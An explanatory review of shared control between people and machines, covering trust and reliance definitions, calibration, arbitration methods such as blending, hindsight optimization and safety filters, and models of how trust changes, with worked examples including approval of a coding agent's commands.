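# Shared control between people and AI: formal models of calibrated trust and what they guarantee

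## What shared control and calibrated trust mean

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the same action. For example, a driver turns the wheel while a lane-keeping system also steers, or a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) for a change and approves or refuses the commands it proposes. How well the pair does depends on how good the machine is and on whether the person goes along with it at the right moments. Control engineers, statisticians and game theorists have modeled this behavior mathematically, and many of their models come with proofs. The proofs often establish something useful without showing whether people will follow the machine when they should and stop following it when they shouldn't.

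Shared control came out of space robotics, where signal delays made direct steering impractical and no robot could yet manage alone. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Engineers there built systems that inferred the operator's task from the inputs and adjusted the robot's motion to fit. They distinguished shared control from "traded control", in which person and machine take turns. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later. Some researchers still distinguish it from shared control, but Hagenow and colleagues use the two names interchangeably, which seems sensible because the field uses them loosely. Any such system needs a rule, called the arbitration, that turns the person's input and the machine's input into one executed action.

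Hagenow and colleagues also counted how many people took part in tests of these systems. Of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means there was no formal user study. Among the studies with more than two, the median was ten, so the papers provide thin evidence about the people who share control.

### A programmer approving commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This form of arbitration is a veto, since the agent can act only if the user approves. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a problem with this rule called "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

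According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This figure measures reliance, the observable behaviour of following the machine or leaving it to act. It measures neither the agent's reliability, which is how often its commands are in fact harmless and useful, nor the user's trust, which is the attitude or expectation behind the approval.

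The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users rely too much on the AI, either. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a flawless reviewer would approve 99%, so users who approve 97% are slightly too cautious. If 10 in 100 are harmful, users with the same approval rate approve at least seven of the ten. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably routine but still reads the rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, which the rate alone doesn't establish.

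Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a purpose-built coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because the experimenters knew the right answer at that prompt, they could identify particular cases of misplaced reliance, which an average approval rate can't reveal. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was defending its decision to replace the prompts by default with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users may well do better than 13.6%. But the stakes were low both early and late in a session, so they don't obviously explain the decline.

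Users also reject 39% of the plans that the same agent proposes, so they don't trust it blindly. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without step-by-step approval but also interrupt it more often. A single measure of reliance would not capture both behaviors.

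### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

The standard definition of trust in this field, from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability matters because a person who has nothing to lose if the machine fails has no need to trust it.

Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other things that affect behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may trust her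 own skill more. People may also have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out.

Many models treat trust as a hidden quantity and infer it from what the person does, so if a model is wrong about how trust relates to reliance, its estimate of trust will also be wrong.

Trust can also fail to match performance. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust (73.2 on the model's scale) and the lowest task success (33.4%). No people took part, so the result reflects the simulation's rules, but it shows that a plausible-looking model can produce high trust and low success together.

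Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effect on the people left in it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought.

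Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who ignore how rare the alarming condition is. As a hypothetical example, if a detector catches 99% of faults, sounds falsely in 1% of healthy cases, and one case in a thousand is faulty, only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that most alarms are false, but will still miss the real fault.

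In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. This is easy to score but somewhat unfair to users who cannot tell which advice is wrong. If an adviser is right 95 times in 100, a user who does worse alone and cannot spot the five errors does best by always following the advice, yet the scoring records five instances of over-reliance. A better standard, which decision theorists have formalized, compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Over-reliance then means following the machine more often than that decision-maker would, and under-reliance means following it less often.

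### Two meanings of "calibration"

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They add two requirements that later writers tend to drop. Resolution requires that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. Specificity requires that trust reflect how good the machine is at a particular function and at a particular moment. The programmers above might judge the agent's average capability accurately and still fail on specificity, because the dangerous command looked to them like the fifty before it.

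*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that checks whether a user's trust is calibrated by computing H − M, where H is an estimate of the user's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A large positive gap counts as over-trust and a large negative one as under-trust. The designer chooses the threshold. The paper states that the program observes neither trust nor trustworthiness. It estimates H from the user's acceptances and ratings, while M depends on a human observer's judgement of how serious each piece of evidence is.

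Statisticians use "calibrated" differently. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where x is the case, p(x) is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equation has to hold for every value v that the forecaster uses. When the forecaster is a machine reporting its own confidence, this property is called calibrated confidence, and it doesn't depend on any person's attitude.

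Calibrated confidence helps people decide how to act. Gopalan and Hu assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without one. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.9p without the umbrella and 0.1(1 − p) with it, so the umbrella is worth carrying once p reaches 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can use it as p in this rule, even if a better forecaster exists.

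But a calibrated forecast may be nearly useless. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The same problem affects language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a case in which a model with well-calibrated confidence gets a quarter of its answers wrong, and reports that cutting that error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of the correct ones.

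Calibration also depends on which cases someone checks. Gopalan and Hu note that a medical predictor can be calibrated across the patient population as a whole but badly miscalibrated for a small group with a particular history. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) adds that users who adapt to a forecast can change the mix of cases, so anyone claiming calibration should state the checks and the conditions under which the claim holds.

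Calibrating a model's confidence may not calibrate people's trust in it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this question with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who judged loan applications. Calibration cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. Reported trust did not change detectably, and people's decisions tracked the predictions about as closely as before. Decisions tracked the predictions more closely when the system also corrected for the way people misread probabilities, which might mean displaying 90% for a calibrated probability of 80%. The version people followed most closely therefore showed figures that were miscalibrated if taken at face value. Each version was tested on only 30 or 35 people, and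 the picnic and loan decisions were hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to decisions with real stakes.

Often the model's confidence doesn't reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 participants, in which people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when they didn't improve accuracy. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old now, but the gap between a model's internal confidence and the user's confidence in it is not unique to them.

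Both meanings of calibration need an answer to check against. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) think the field forgets this. Their example is a hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter from a storm. It is unclear whether trust in the tool was well placed until someone settles what the hiker wanted, and the tool's advice may itself change that. The objection is fair and limits the models, but it matters much less for lane-keeping or a command that deletes a database, where people largely agree on what counts as failure.

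### Some tools from the mathematics

The state of a system is the information about its present condition needed to predict what it will do next. For a car in a lane, that might be its position, heading and speed. Models of shared control often add the driver's trust. Feedback means that a system's output affects its later input. For example, when the machine fails, the driver trusts it less and takes over more often, and so sees less of how it performs. A resting point of such a loop is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. A stable point can still be undesirable, as when a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees keeps bringing a room back to that temperature.

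Trust cannot be observed directly, so a robot has to infer it from behavior, such as whether the person grabbed the controls. The standard model for planning with a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, and "partially observable" means that the planner has only indirect evidence of the state. The robot keeps a probability for each possible level of trust, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time.

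Regret is the total payoff a learner has lost so far compared with always taking the best action. If regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, the average loss per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. A proof that this average keeps falling toward zero shows that the learner's average payoff approaches that of the best action. The strength of this guarantee depends on which alternatives "best" is chosen from. Many theorems compare the learner only with the best single action repeated in every round.

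A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, but it can be a poor outcome for both. Suppose a coding agent doesn't explain its commands, and checking them without explanations takes longer than it is worth. The user then approves everything, so explanations would only slow the agent down. Neither gains by changing alone, though both might prefer that the agent explain its commands and the user actually check them.

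### Four guarantees that get confused

A theorem about shared control may promise any of the following.

1. The executed action is safe. Whatever the person and the machine ask for, the command that goes through stays inside set limits. This can hold for a user who pays no attention whatever, which is much of its appeal. That user may still approve a harmless command that does the wrong job.
2. Trust settles. After a failure or a lucky streak, the person's trust returns to a resting level. The level may be 0.9 for a machine that succeeds 60% of the time.
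3. Losses stay bounded. The pair's regret remains below some limit, or grows ever more slowly. If the comparison is with the best single action, and "approve everything" is that action, a user who approves everything has no regret at all and catches no dangerous commands. With a stricter comparison, the machine may be doing all the learning and making up for a person who relies on it badly.
4. The person relies in the right cases: where following the machine has the higher expected payoff, given what the person can know, and not elsewhere.

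Only the fourth is calibrated reliance. Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee it, since a user who correctly believes that 97% of commands are harmless may have no idea which ones to refuse. Calibrated reliance doesn't guarantee the other three either. A person who relies exactly as the available information warrants will sometimes approve a disastrous command because the information was poor.

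## How a person's and a machine's commands are combined

A veto like the programmer's works for one proposal at a time. Robot arms and cars need an arbitration rule, which combines the two commands into one, because the person and the machine steer at the same moment and the motors can follow only one command. The rule also determines what counts as relying on the machine, which may be letting go of the joystick or just not resisting the machine's input.

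### Averaging the two commands

Linear blending takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_machine

Here u_person is the person's command (a joystick velocity, say), u_machine is the command the machine would give on its own, and α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Hagenow and colleagues found input blending in 32 of the 195 papers they reviewed; only optimization methods were more common.

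Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave blending its best-known form in 2013. The machine predicts the person's goal from their movements so far and plans a path to it, and α rises with the machine's confidence in that prediction. They also showed that several older methods are special cases of blending, each with a particular choice of α. For instance, an automatic takeover is the case where α jumps from 0 to 1.

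One measure of confidence from their experiments is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target and D is a cutoff. If D is 40 cm and the hand is 10 cm from a cup, confidence is 0.75. Setting α to that value gives the machine's command three quarters of the weight. Distance is a crude guide to what the person wants, because confidence is just as high when the hand is passing the cup on its way to a block.

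This kind of blending also starts helping late. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people steered a robot arm toward one of three bites of food. The blending method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to assist, and it assisted only 31% of the time.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raises a more basic objection, that averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. His example is a field of obstacles, but the same problem arises with a single tree. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a tree one metre wide. The person steers to pass two metres left of its centre, and the machine steers to pass two metres right. If the machine's command has weight α, the blended path passes 4α − 2 metres to the right of centre, so α = 0.5 steers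 the chair into the middle of the tree. Even if the chair had no width, every α between 0.375 and 0.625 would cause a collision. A larger α takes the chair safely to the right but overrules the person's choice, which was also safe, while a smaller α leaves the person steering with little assistance.

Trautman shows that the best compromise between the person's and the machine's commands is exactly a weighted average under two assumptions. The first is that the machine has one best route, with a bell-shaped spread of acceptable paths around it. The second is that the penalty for departing from the person's command has the same shape. The person's weight is then σ/(σ + γ), where σ is the variance of the machine's route and γ measures how freely the machine may depart from the person's command. A tree in the way breaks the first assumption, because the machine then has two good routes with a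 bad one between them.

Trautman's alternative keeps all the routes and picks the combination with the highest joint probability. Suppose the machine's model gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. The method multiplies each weight by an agreement score, exp(−distance²/2γ), where distance is measured from the person's path. The left-hand route matches that path, so its weight stays at 0.4. The right-hand route is four metres away, so with γ = 2 its weight drops to about 0.01, and the chair goes left.

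He proves that blending is generally suboptimal whenever either party has more than one plausible route. The proof measures optimality by his own joint probability, so the result partly follows from his modeling choice. The tree example doesn't depend on that choice. The paper reports no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), other researchers have since applied the method to wheelchair navigation.

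### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the hidden state is the person's goal. The robot keeps a probability for each possible goal, rather than committing to a single guess, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every joystick input. The update assumes that people mostly move efficiently, so an input that would be a detour on the way to a cup lowers the probability that the cup is the goal.

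The robot must then act on those probabilities. Finding an exact solution is intractable when positions and speeds vary continuously, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization. For each possible action and goal, the robot calculates the remaining cost, assuming the goal will be revealed at the next step. It then averages each action's costs, weighting each goal by its current probability, and picks the action with the lowest average.

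Suppose a cup stands ahead to the left and a block ahead to the right, with the remaining seconds after each move as follows.

| Move | If the goal is the cup | If the goal is the block |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 |
| Left | 7 | 11 |
| Right | 11 | 7 |

When both goals are equally likely, moving forward takes 8 seconds on average and turning either way takes 9, so the arm moves forward, which helps even while the goal is uncertain. It turns left only once the probability that the person wants the cup passes 75%. Because the calculation assumes the goal is about to become clear, the robot never makes a move just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because people using a joystick constantly supply information and would probably dislike being tested.

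Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, compared hindsight optimization with blending. Ten people with robotics experience used both to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joystick less, but they felt more in control with blending. One participant admitted to being a little faster with hindsight optimization but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also leaned toward preferring blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), where 4 was neutral. That preference wasn't statistically significant in this small group.

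In the harder feeding task, the preference was reversed. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people, who speared their chosen bite more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or no help.

Whether the people in the first study relied too little on the machine depends on what counts as payoff. Someone who resists an assistant that would get them there sooner is under-relying if only time matters, but may be relying on it as much as they should if they would give up a few seconds to stay in control. The robot's cost function penalized departing from the person's command, but the penalty was the same for everyone, however much they valued control.

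### Steering as a game

Blending and hindsight optimization both give the machine a model of the person, but the person in the model doesn't respond to the machine. In a game-theoretic model, the person can respond. In a linear-quadratic steering game, the driver and the lane-keeping system are two controllers acting on one car. "Linear" means the car's motion is a weighted sum of its current state and the two steering inputs. "Quadratic" means each controller's penalty grows with the square of the car's distance from that controller's preferred path and the square of the controller's effort.

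In a one-step version, the driver applies effort u₁ and the system applies effort u₂, and the car ends up y = u₁ + u₂ metres to the left. The driver's target for y is d and the system's is m. The driver chooses u₁ to minimise (y − d)² + r·u₁², and the system chooses u₂ to minimise (y − m)² + r·u₂², where r is the weight on effort. At the Nash equilibrium, y = (d + m)/(2 + r).

Suppose the driver wants to move one metre left around a pothole that the system doesn't detect, so d = 1 and m = 0, and effort has a low weight, r = 0.1. Alone, the driver would apply 0.91 units of effort and move the car 0.91 metres. In the game she applies 5.2 units, the system pushes back with 4.8, and the car moves 0.48 metres. Her cost rises from 0.09 to 3.0. The system's cost is 2.5, but would be 0.8 if it let the driver steer alone. Both costs would then be lower, but neither side can reduce its own cost by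 changing only its own effort.

The full game runs over many time steps, and each player's best steering is a linear response to the car's position, heading and speed. Solving a pair of linked equations, called coupled Riccati equations, gives both responses. This solution assumes that both players know how the car responds and what the other is trying to do. A driver at equilibrium therefore already predicts the system correctly, which is much of what calibrated trust was supposed to provide.

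The game-theoretic model also fails to steer around the tree, because a quadratic cost has a single lowest point and so can't express "left or right, but not the middle". With targets two metres to either side, the formula gives y = 0, the middle path.

### Proving that the combined behavior is safe

One way to keep blending from turning safe inputs into a crash is to check the blended behavior before the robot moves. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) does this for a wheelchair that has to leave a room without hitting a wandering robot vacuum cleaner.

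The method models the room as a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP with nothing hidden. The model lists the probability of every outcome for each position and command. The method then uses recorded commands to estimate how likely the person is to give each command in each situation. The designer sets a requirement, such as a 70% chance of reaching the exit without a crash. An algorithm searches for the behavior that meets the requirement while changing the person's probabilities as little as possible. It tries a limit on the change, tests whether any behavior within that limit meets the requirement, and narrows the range of possible limits by repeated halving. The machine's share of the commands is then calculated from the blending equation.

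This kind of blending mixes the probabilities of commands rather than averaging their directions. If the person's command is "up" and the machine's is "right", an equal blend moves the chair up half the time and right half the time, never diagonally. A chair that wavered between two routes could still crash, but the 70% applies to the whole journey, so it already accounts for the wavering.

In one test on an 8-by-8 grid, a participant acting on their own habits had a 54.6% chance of success. The repaired behavior raised this above 70% without changing any command's probability by more than about 0.03. Stricter requirements override the person more. In a simulated drone mission, meeting a 70% requirement with a loose time limit changed command probabilities by at most 0.054, while a 90% requirement with a tight limit changed them by up to 0.598, so in some situations the drone hardly followed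 the operator.

The guarantee holds if the model of the room is right and the person behaves as estimated. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 commands from the person, each a sincere attempt at the task, are needed to keep the error in the success probability below 0.05 with 99% confidence. The room also has to be small. When Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu tested the first version of the method in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016), adding a second moving obstacle to the same grid raised the number of states from 2,304 to 82,944, and the computer ran out of memory.

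Cubuktepe and colleagues also state that the person in their model doesn't adapt to the assistance. Someone who notices that the chair avoids the vacuum cleaner by itself may stop looking out for it, and the estimate of their habits would then be out of date. The proof assumes that reliance stays fixed, so it can't show whether that reliance is warranted.

### Filters that change unsafe commands

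A safety filter passes on the person's command unless that command would lead to danger, in which case it substitutes the nearest safe one. It doesn't need a model of the person's habits. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as an optimization problem that minimizes the squared difference between the executed command and the person's, subject to the next state lying in a set S.

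The safety guarantee depends on S, which must exclude more than collisions because a cart can be clear of the wall and already going too fast to stop. Chaubey and colleagues therefore require every state in S to have a permitted command that keeps the next state in S under any disturbance within known limits. For example, a cart that can brake at 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, so when it is ten metres from a wall, any speed up to about 6.3 m/s is in S. At 6 m/s, the filter has to start braking when little more than nine metres remain, whatever the operator commands, so a cart that starts in S never hits the wall.

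Filters differ in how they feel to the person. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last-resort" filter that does nothing until the final moment and then takes over completely. The paper's alternative makes earlier, gentler corrections. It uses a control barrier function, whose value measures the safety margin and falls below zero when safety is lost. The filter lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. If the fraction is 20% and the margin is 10, the next margin must be at least 8, and the one after that at least 6.4, so the margin never becomes negative.

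Oh and colleagues tested this with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. Compared with no assistance, their filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the drivers' sense of agency, and drivers found it more comfortable than a last-resort filter. But the simulator's physics were too complicated to write down, so they trained a neural network to estimate the margin. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the network's estimates are accurate. Chaubey and colleagues keep the proof, but they have to assume linear motion, known obstacles and bounded disturbances.

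Filters can also correct blended commands. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter after the blending step, where the program converts the desired motion of a robot's hand into joint movements. The robot spent less time violating its safety limits and kept farther from obstacles, and users reported more trust. Chaubey and colleagues also found higher trust, in a simulator study with 66 people.

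More trust may well be appropriate for a safer machine, but a higher rating doesn't show that people know when the filter will fail, and the proof can't show it either. The cart's guarantee holds for every possible command, so a careful operator who brakes in good time and one who holds the throttle open and relies on the filter to brake both stop short of the wall. If a wet floor halves the braking power, stopping from 6 m/s takes 18 metres, and the second operator hits the wall.

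A filter can also be wrong when the person is right. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which an operator guiding a robot through a crowd hears that an elevator is coming and knows the way ahead will soon clear. A filter that ignores "unsafe" commands overrides her and sends the robot toward the side, where it gets stuck between the pedestrians and the elevator. A filter would be right to refuse her command if it couldn't tell a well-informed operator from a careless one, but she would still have no way to use her better information.

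### Assistance as the thing being steered

In all these methods except the game, the designer works from the machine's side and treats the person as a source of input. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, instead treat the person as steering a system made up of the robot and its assistance. Changing the assistance therefore changes what the person has to steer. People then adapt their inputs to get what they want, and the goal-guessing model's assumptions about what those inputs mean no longer hold.

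Aronson and Short apply this to the assistance rule of Javdani and colleagues. Written in logarithms, the Bayesian update adds each new input to a running total, and control engineers call such a system an integrator. Suppose each push toward the cup doubles the odds that the cup is the goal. After ten pushes, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the person then changes her mind, she needs ten equally clear pushes toward the block just to get back to even odds. The longer she pursued the first goal, the longer the robot takes to respond to the change.

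Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the running total by a constant k below 1 at every step, so that older inputs count for less. With k = 0.8, the total can't exceed the equivalent of five pushes, and four pushes the other way reverse it however long the person pursued the first goal. The robot's confidence in any goal also never exceeds odds of about 32 to 1. They haven't tested the change on users.

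Their analysis also shows that some movements become impossible. When assistance alone drives the robot in open space, every motion points toward a listed goal or somewhere between them, so a person who wants an unlisted object can't steer away from the listed ones. She can still move the robot between the goals, but only by using her inputs to shift the goals' probabilities. The robot settles at the average of the goal positions, weighted by those probabilities. If the cup is at 0 cm, the block is at 60 cm and the odds are two to one for the cup, the hand comes to rest at 20 cm. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed can be changed only through cruise control.

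The restriction is weaker in the robot Javdani and colleagues tested, because their program added the person's joystick command to the assistance. The indirectness may still help explain why people who finished sooner felt less in control.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt to the assistance. In the grasping study, some participants who liked the assistance let the robot do most of the task and only nudged it toward the right object. Others, who preferred blending, often pushed against the assistance. The model assumed that both groups were steering as if no assistance existed. In another user study, Aronson and Short found that people explored how the assistance behaved, reasoned about it and changed their inputs on purpose. Some discovered how to make the robot stop between goals by balancing the probabilities it assigned to them, although they hadn't been told that it used probabilities.

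Neither an approval rate nor a count of overrides would capture how skillfully these users were relying on the machine. A designer who can't predict such strategies can at least limit the damage from misreading them. *A robust human-autonomy collaboration framework with experimental validation* (2024) describes flight-control assistance that adjusts its strength so that it doesn't interfere when its estimate of the pilot's intention is wrong. In tests, performance improved when the estimate was right, and pilots kept control of the aircraft when it was wrong.

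### When the machine adapts to the person

A machine can also adjust its reliance on the operator. *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control of Crane Automation* (Broad, Schultz and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the machine's trust in the operator set the operator's share of control. In the blending equation, α falls as this trust rises. The "trust" here is a computed score, not the attitude that Lee and See define.

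According to the paper's title, operators needed less control effort when the score adapted to them. This result concerns the machine's reliance on the person. An operator could have the right share of control and still misjudge when the crane's automation will fail. The choice of score also matters. If it rewards operators for doing what the machine would have done, it will penalize the operator who acted differently because she heard the elevator.

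Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues let both sides adapt. As Javdani and colleagues describe the work, each person has a hidden "adaptability", the chance that they will switch to the robot's preferred goal when its actions point that way. The robot estimates this quantity during the task by solving a POMDP, and uses it to decide whether to lead or to follow. (Later models put the person's trust in the place of adaptability.)

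Suppose a person and a robot are moving a table. The robot's route is worth 10 points and the person's is worth 6, but they score nothing if neither gives way. If the robot insists on its route, the expected score is 10 times the probability that the person will give way (their adaptability). The robot should therefore insist only if that probability is above 60%, and otherwise take the person's route.

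The method handles disagreement more sensibly than averaging does, though Javdani and colleagues note that it becomes intractable when positions and movements vary continuously. It also depends on the values the robot assigns to the routes. A highly adaptable person follows the robot whether the 10 points are real or a mistake in its model, so high adaptability isn't calibrated reliance. The robot would need to estimate how well the person can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, which adaptability doesn't measure.

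## How trust changes with experience

A person who has watched a robot fail will probably be slower to defer to it next time. Researchers describe such changes with an update equation, which computes trust after an interaction from trust before it and what happened during it. Designers mostly want these equations so that a machine can take its user's trust into account when it plans, but experiments can also test the equations' predictions about people.

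### Linear updates

The simplest version is a linear state-space model, in which trust is the state:

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·u(k) + c

Here k counts time steps, and u is an input such as how well the machine performed or how difficult the road is. The fraction of trust that carries over from one step to the next is a, b sets how strongly the input affects trust, and c is a constant added at each step. If a is between 0 and 1 and the input stays the same, trust settles at (b·u + c)/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = c = 0.04, trust moves toward 0.8 while the machine performs well (u = 1) and toward 0.4 while it performs badly (u = 0), covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step.

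Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted this equation to 16 people in a driving simulator. The car could steer and control its speed, but drivers had to be ready to take over. The input was whether a construction zone was present. At red lights and stop signs, drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100, and each rating had its own linear equation. The model also gives each driver a threshold for each rating. It predicts that the driver will use the automation when trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. For nine of the 16 drivers, the typical error was within ten points on all three ratings. Among those nine, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk on average.

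The automation in that study never made a mistake, so the results can't show how failures affect trust. A linear model would also represent their effect poorly, because it uses the same a and b whether the machine does well or badly, so trust rises as easily as it falls. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), which measured drivers' trust at successive intersections, trust fell sharply when the automation proved imperfect and recovered gradually. One remedy is to let the coefficients vary with events, as in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), where they depend on the incident, whether the vehicle could handle it, and whether the person took over.

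### Stable trust at the wrong level

A switched-linear model uses separate linear equations for good and bad performance. For example, a success might add 0.1(1 − T) to trust, T, and a failure might remove 0.3T. Trust of 0.75 would then fall to 0.525 after one failure and need about six successes in a row to recover.

If the machine succeeds with probability p, the average change per interaction is 0.1p(1 − T) − 0.3(1 − p)T. Gains and losses cancel at

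T* = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

For a machine that is right 90% of the time, T* is 0.09/0.12, or 0.75. This resting point is stable because the gap between it and average trust shrinks by 12% with each interaction. After 20 interactions, people who start at 0.2 will average about 0.71, and people who start at 0.95 will average about 0.77. Each person's trust will keep fluctuating, but more experience won't raise the average to the machine's accuracy of 0.9.

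The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of success are 9 to 1. A failure weighs three times as much as a success, so the odds that correspond to T* are a third as high, 3 to 1. Trust settles at the machine's true reliability only if the two weights are equal, unless the machine is always right or always wrong. Over-trust can be just as stable as under-trust. If someone gives a success six times the weight of a failure, their trust in a machine that is right 60% of the time settles at 0.9.

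Whether this harms reliance depends on how well the operator does without the machine. Suppose she succeeds 80% of the time on her own and uses the machine, which succeeds 90% of the time, only when her trust in it exceeds 0.8. She will often do the job herself when the machine would do it better. The resting level of 0.75 also assumes that she sees every outcome. If she learns how the machine performs only by using it, her trust stops changing once it falls below 0.8, because she sees no more successes.

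At the resting point, total gains in trust equal total losses, even though each failure lowers trust more than each success raises it. In Kalluri's simulation, total losses were smaller than total gains in every scenario, although each failure again had a larger effect than each success. Totals over a long period are therefore a poor measure of how strongly a person reacts to a single failure.

### The supervisors of a robot swarm

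*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) tested a switched-linear model with 51 participants. They supervised a simulated group of robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors, using a slider to set how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. During the search, participants also solved subtraction problems for points. They reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. After a one-minute practice, everyone completed two full sessions. The researchers fitted the model to the first session and tested it on the second.

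The main equation is T(k+1) = A·T(k) + B·P(k) + G, where T(k) is trust at step k and P is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. The equation has one set of coefficients for when P is negative and another for when it is zero or positive. Extra equations near 0% and 100% keep trust within its range. The fitting procedure excluded unstable coefficients from both versions of the main equation, so the study is not evidence that people's trust is stable.

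A clustering algorithm then sorted people by their two values of A:

- 59.2% were "ambivalent", with about equal persistence after good and bad performance.
- 32.6% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
- 8.2% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern.

The shares fit 49 people, split into 29, 16 and 4, but not 51, because no whole number of people out of 51 gives 59.2%. The paper mentions no exclusions, so it is unclear who the missing two were. They may have been left out because the equations can't be solved for someone whose reported trust never changes. Either way, the optimistic group seems to consist of four people.

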